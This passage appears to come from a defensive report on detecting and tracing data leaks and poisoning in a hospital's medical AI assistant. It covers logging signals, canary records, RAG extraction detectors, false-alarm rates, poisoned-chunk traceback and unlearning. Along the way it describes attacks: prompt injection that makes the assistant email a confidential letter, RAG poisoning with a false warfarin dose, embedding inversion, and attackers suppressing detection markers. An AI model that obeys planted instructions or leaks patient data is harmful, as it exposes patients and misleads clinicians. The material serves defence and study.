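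*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that uses DLP in the same position, on requests to outside models. Depending on the use, its software blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. According to the paper, detection is probabilistic and reduces exposure but can't guarantee that nothing gets through.

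These experiments support the claim that standard scanners can miss many leaks in model output and that better methods exist. The vendors' claim is broader. None of the experiments tested a commercial DLP product on a medical assistant's answers, so they give no figure that a hospital could use for its own system.

### Where perimeter controls do help

Deloitte's open knowledge base was an ordinary exposed endpoint. A scan of the organisation's internet-facing addresses would list it, and a firewall can restrict who connects to it.

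A gateway in front of the assistant can limit requests per account. Someone who needs thousands of attempts to extract one memorised passage then has to slow down or obtain more accounts. This protection may weaken over time. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer attacks for copying a model need fewer queries, which makes them harder to detect.

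If the hospital runs the assistant itself, a firewall can enforce a list of approved destinations and log attempts to reach any others. It would not stop an attacker from relaying data through an approved service, as in SearchLeak.

DLP works well on an unmodified labelled file. If a planted instruction makes the assistant attach a confidential letter to an outgoing email, the letter keeps its label and the DLP rule applies. The rule doesn't apply if the assistant copies three sentences from the letter into its reply, because the copied text has no label. The hospital could narrow this gap by having the assistant's software give each answer the strictest label of any document in the prompt.

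### Signals inside the application

The most useful evidence is in the application itself, where the question, the retrieved chunks and the answer exist in readable form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper from February 2026, list signals for 14 kinds of threat. They argue that organisations should treat failures of these systems as expected events and prepare to investigate them. Several of their signals apply to the attacks on the hospital, although each one also has an innocent explanation:

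| Signal | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for token probabilities, or repeated requests for the most likely output | Extraction or membership inference | A developer testing the assistant |
| Many nearly identical questions | Extraction of one record | A doctor rewording a misunderstood question |
| Embedding requests that move closer and closer to one point | Embedding inversion through the hospital's own service | Someone editing and re-indexing a document |
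| Broad questions that retrieve many unrelated chunks | Extraction of the knowledge base | A clinical audit |
| One chunk that appears in answers to unrelated questions | A planted rule or instruction | A general hospital policy |
| A recent change by an unusual author to a retrieved chunk | RAG poisoning | A new member of staff |
| Daily use just below the query limit | Slow extraction | A busy department |

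The paper gives no detection rates for these signals, so it is more useful as a list of what to log than as evidence that the alarms would work. The third signal also disappears if the thief runs the same embedding model on their own hardware.

To use these signals, the hospital has to record for each answer who asked, when, which model version and settings produced it, which chunks the search returned and which tools the assistant called. Somebody may edit a document after the answer, so the log should include each chunk's author and hash as well as its name. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. By comparing the reader's identity with each document's access list, the hospital can also check whether permission-aware retrieval failed.

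Such a log is a new store of patient data. Zhang and colleagues describe leaks through logs and dashboards as a separate threat, and suggest measuring how many sensitive fields the software masks before saving them. The hospital could delete the text of questions and answers after a few weeks and keep the chunk names, hashes and times for longer.

### Marker records

A marker record, also called a honeytoken or canary, is an invented entry with no legitimate use, so its appearance anywhere is a warning. The hospital could add a discharge letter for an invented patient and include an email address that it monitors. If that address appears in an answer or receives a message, somebody has probably extracted data.

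Markers are especially valuable against offline inversion because they still work after the theft. *PHANTOM* (2026) makes this point about decoy credentials, which can raise an alert when the thief tries to use them, even if nobody noticed the original breach. Similarly, a marker in stolen embeddings exposes the theft only if the thief inverts them and writes to the invented patient's address.

Decoys must look real. Automated scanners standing in for an attacker flagged PHANTOM's tailored decoys as suspicious in 13% of cases, compared with 39.1% for decoys from fixed templates. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes markers made from random characters, rare words or obviously false facts. Random characters are easy to search for but easy for an attacker to spot. A false medical fact would be dangerous in a hospital because the assistant might repeat it to a doctor. Even an invented patient could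 distort a count of people on warfarin, so the software should remove marker records from genuine results and log that the search returned them.

Markers in the fine-tuning data can also reveal memorisation, as the invented medicine names did in the experiments on synthetic patient records. If a hospital finds its marker in an answer but in none of the retrieved chunks, it has strong evidence that the text came from the model's weights.

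Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, use temporary markers to detect extraction while it is happening:

1. The software inserts random strings into the retrieved chunks before the model reads them. An honest answer has no reason to include them.
2. It checks each part of the answer before releasing it to the user, and stops if a marker appears.
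3. At the same time, it runs the question again with an added instruction to output the markers. The user does not see this second answer.
4. If the markers are missing from the second answer, something in the question has probably suppressed them, and the software raises an alert.

The second run helps mainly against an attacker who knows about the markers. For ordinary extraction attempts, detection was 98.2% without the second run and 99.2% with it. When attackers tried to suppress the markers, the second run raised detection from 51.8% to 94.1%, and when they tried to disguise the output, it raised detection from 23.4% to 95.6%. On a collection of medical conversations, the strongest attack recovered 97.4% of chunks without the full method and 1.6% with it. False alarms occurred on 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions.

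This is strong evidence that the defence works against bulk copying, though the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks that tried to evade it. The defence also nearly doubled the computation. Xie and colleagues explicitly do not promise that it protects individual facts, which an answer can reveal without copying a chunk or a marker.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal use

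When each question looks harmless, a group of questions may still look unusual. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test this idea on attackers who copy a model by training another one on its answers. They did not test the extraction of private data, so their detection rates may not carry over to the hospital. The detector works like this:

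1. It embeds a collection of past questions that the operator believes to be harmless.
2. It draws many pairs of batches from this collection and measures how much the batches in each pair differ. The threshold is the value that 95% of these differences stay below.
3. It embeds the next 1,500 incoming questions and measures their average difference from 20 harmless batches.
4. It flags the whole window if the result is above the threshold.

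The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. Writing k for the similarity of two embeddings, X for the harmless batch and Y for the new one, its square is

average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

This is close to zero when both batches contain the same mix of questions, and rises when the new batch has a different mix.

Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the questions were hostile, 93.7% of windows in which 10% were hostile, and 59.0% of windows in which 5% were. One rival method caught 70.5% at the 5% level but also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows. In tests on five of the combinations with windows of only 100 questions, the detector caught 1.2% at the 5% level.

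Large windows are awkward for a hospital. A doctor who asks 20 questions a day would take 75 days to fill a window of 1,500 questions. Pooling everyone's questions is faster but dilutes the attack. If the hospital handles 1,500 questions a day, an attacker's 200 questions make up 13% of the window when sent in one day, but less than 1% when spread evenly over 20 days.

The collection of past questions must also be free of hostile ones. When hostile questions made up 5% of the supposedly harmless collection, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows. Normal use also changes, for example during a flu epidemic, so the hospital would have to update the collection without adding questions from an attacker who works slowly.

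### Why a good detector can still raise mostly false alarms

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 alerts is real.

The share of alerts that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate:

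| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At five minutes per alert, the detector in the first row would create more than 800 hours of work. Blocking every flagged request automatically would avoid this work but refuse about 10,000 legitimate questions, some of them urgent.

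The published detectors face the same problem. At Xie and colleagues' false-alarm rates of 0.08% to 0.15%, a million harmless questions would produce 800 to 1,500 false alerts. If the method caught 99 of the 100 attacks, between 1 in 9 and 1 in 16 alerts would be real. A small team could review that many alerts over several months, but probably not in a day.

Grouping requests into windows reduces the number of alerts. A million requests make about 667 windows of 1,500, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3% gives about two false alerts. But somebody has to examine all 1,500 requests behind each alert. If all 100 hostile requests fell into one window, they would make up 6.7% of it, and Liu and colleagues' detector would often succeed at that level, but if the attacker spread them evenly, most windows would contain none.

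Requiring two signals can also help. If two detectors each had the rates in the table's first row and made independent errors, they would both flag about 90 real attacks and 100 harmless requests. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a doctor conducting an audit may ask many broad questions and set off both detectors. Marker records avoid many false alarms because legitimate use should almost never trigger them, so they are a better reason to alert someone at night than an unusual question.

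### Tracing a leak to its source

Suppose an answer reveals Mrs Adler's phone number to a doctor who should not have it. The number could come from the weights, the knowledge base, another part of the prompt or a tool, and the repair depends on which one it was. The log lets the hospital work through the possibilities:

1. Search the logged input for the number. If it appears in a retrieved chunk, the knowledge base supplied it, and the access list shows whether the permission check failed.
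2. Check the other parts of the prompt, including fixed instructions, earlier messages and saved memories. A number in a saved memory may come from another conversation.
3. Check the results that tools returned. A calendar or patient database may have sent more fields than the task needed.
4. If the number is in none of these, ask the same model version again without retrieval or tools. If it still produces the number, the weights are the likely source.
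5. Put the question to the original model without the hospital's fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model gives the number, the discharge letters are the likely source.

Steps 4 and 5 are extraction tests, so they need many repetitions and comparison numbers, and failing to extract a number doesn't prove that it is absent from the weights. If the same number is in both a chunk and the training data, the hospital should rerun the question with only the chunk removed to see whether deleting the letter from the archive is enough.

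Investigating a false answer means finding the text that caused it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems and defences against them, describes methods that trace an answer to a part of the prompt or to a document. Some rerun the model with passages removed, while others use the model's internal attention signals.

The method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) retrieves the texts closest to the question, identifies the ones responsible for the wrong answer and repeats the search until no planted text remains among the top results. It repeats the search because deleting one planted text lets another move up. In the warfarin example, planted text E ranked too low to reach the model, but it would enter the top five once the others were deleted.

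A planted sentence can also sit inside a genuine 40-page protocol that the hospital wants to keep. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a method that narrows the search to the exact characters responsible for a wrong answer. It starts from the question, the wrong answer and the logged list of retrieved chunks, so it works only if the hospital kept that list. Neither method identifies who planted the text. For that, the hospital needs the document's edit history and the login records.

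### Deleting a document and removing a memory

The hospital can find a planted document and delete it, along with its embeddings and every stored copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how long the old embedding remains after a correction, because the assistant can still retrieve the false text until it is removed. The hospital should then ask the original question again in several wordings. It should also use the log to find every doctor who received an answer based on the document, since deleting a false dose from the archive does not correct prescriptions already written.

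Memorised text has no such location. In a simplified form, each training step changes the weights θ like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

Here xₜ is the letter used in that step, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of the change. If Mrs Adler's letter was used in step 100, it changed the weights used to compute step 101, and so affected every later step. Subtracting the change made in step 100 would leave these later effects in place. It could also damage what the model learned from other letters, because they all adjust the same weights.

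The dependable fix is to retrain the model without the letter. This is feasible for the hospital's own fine-tuning, because the hospital can return to the original model and repeat a short training run. If it used LoRA, it can delete the small set of added weights and train a new set. It also has to delete old copies of the fine-tuned model, including those at its supplier, and test the new model for the same leak.

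Unlearning avoids the cost of retraining, but the removed facts can resurface. The hospital could use unlearning or an output filter as a temporary measure while it retrains.

A planted document's effects can become harder to undo if the hospital fine-tunes its next model on old conversations. The assistant's false answers about warfarin then become training examples, and deleting the document no longer removes the claim. The hospital should therefore exclude every affected answer from future training data, which again requires a log of the chunks used for each answer.

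If the leak comes from the original model, the hospital can't retrain it. The hospital can report the problem to the developer, filter the known text or switch to another model, but people elsewhere who use the original model may still be able to extract the text.
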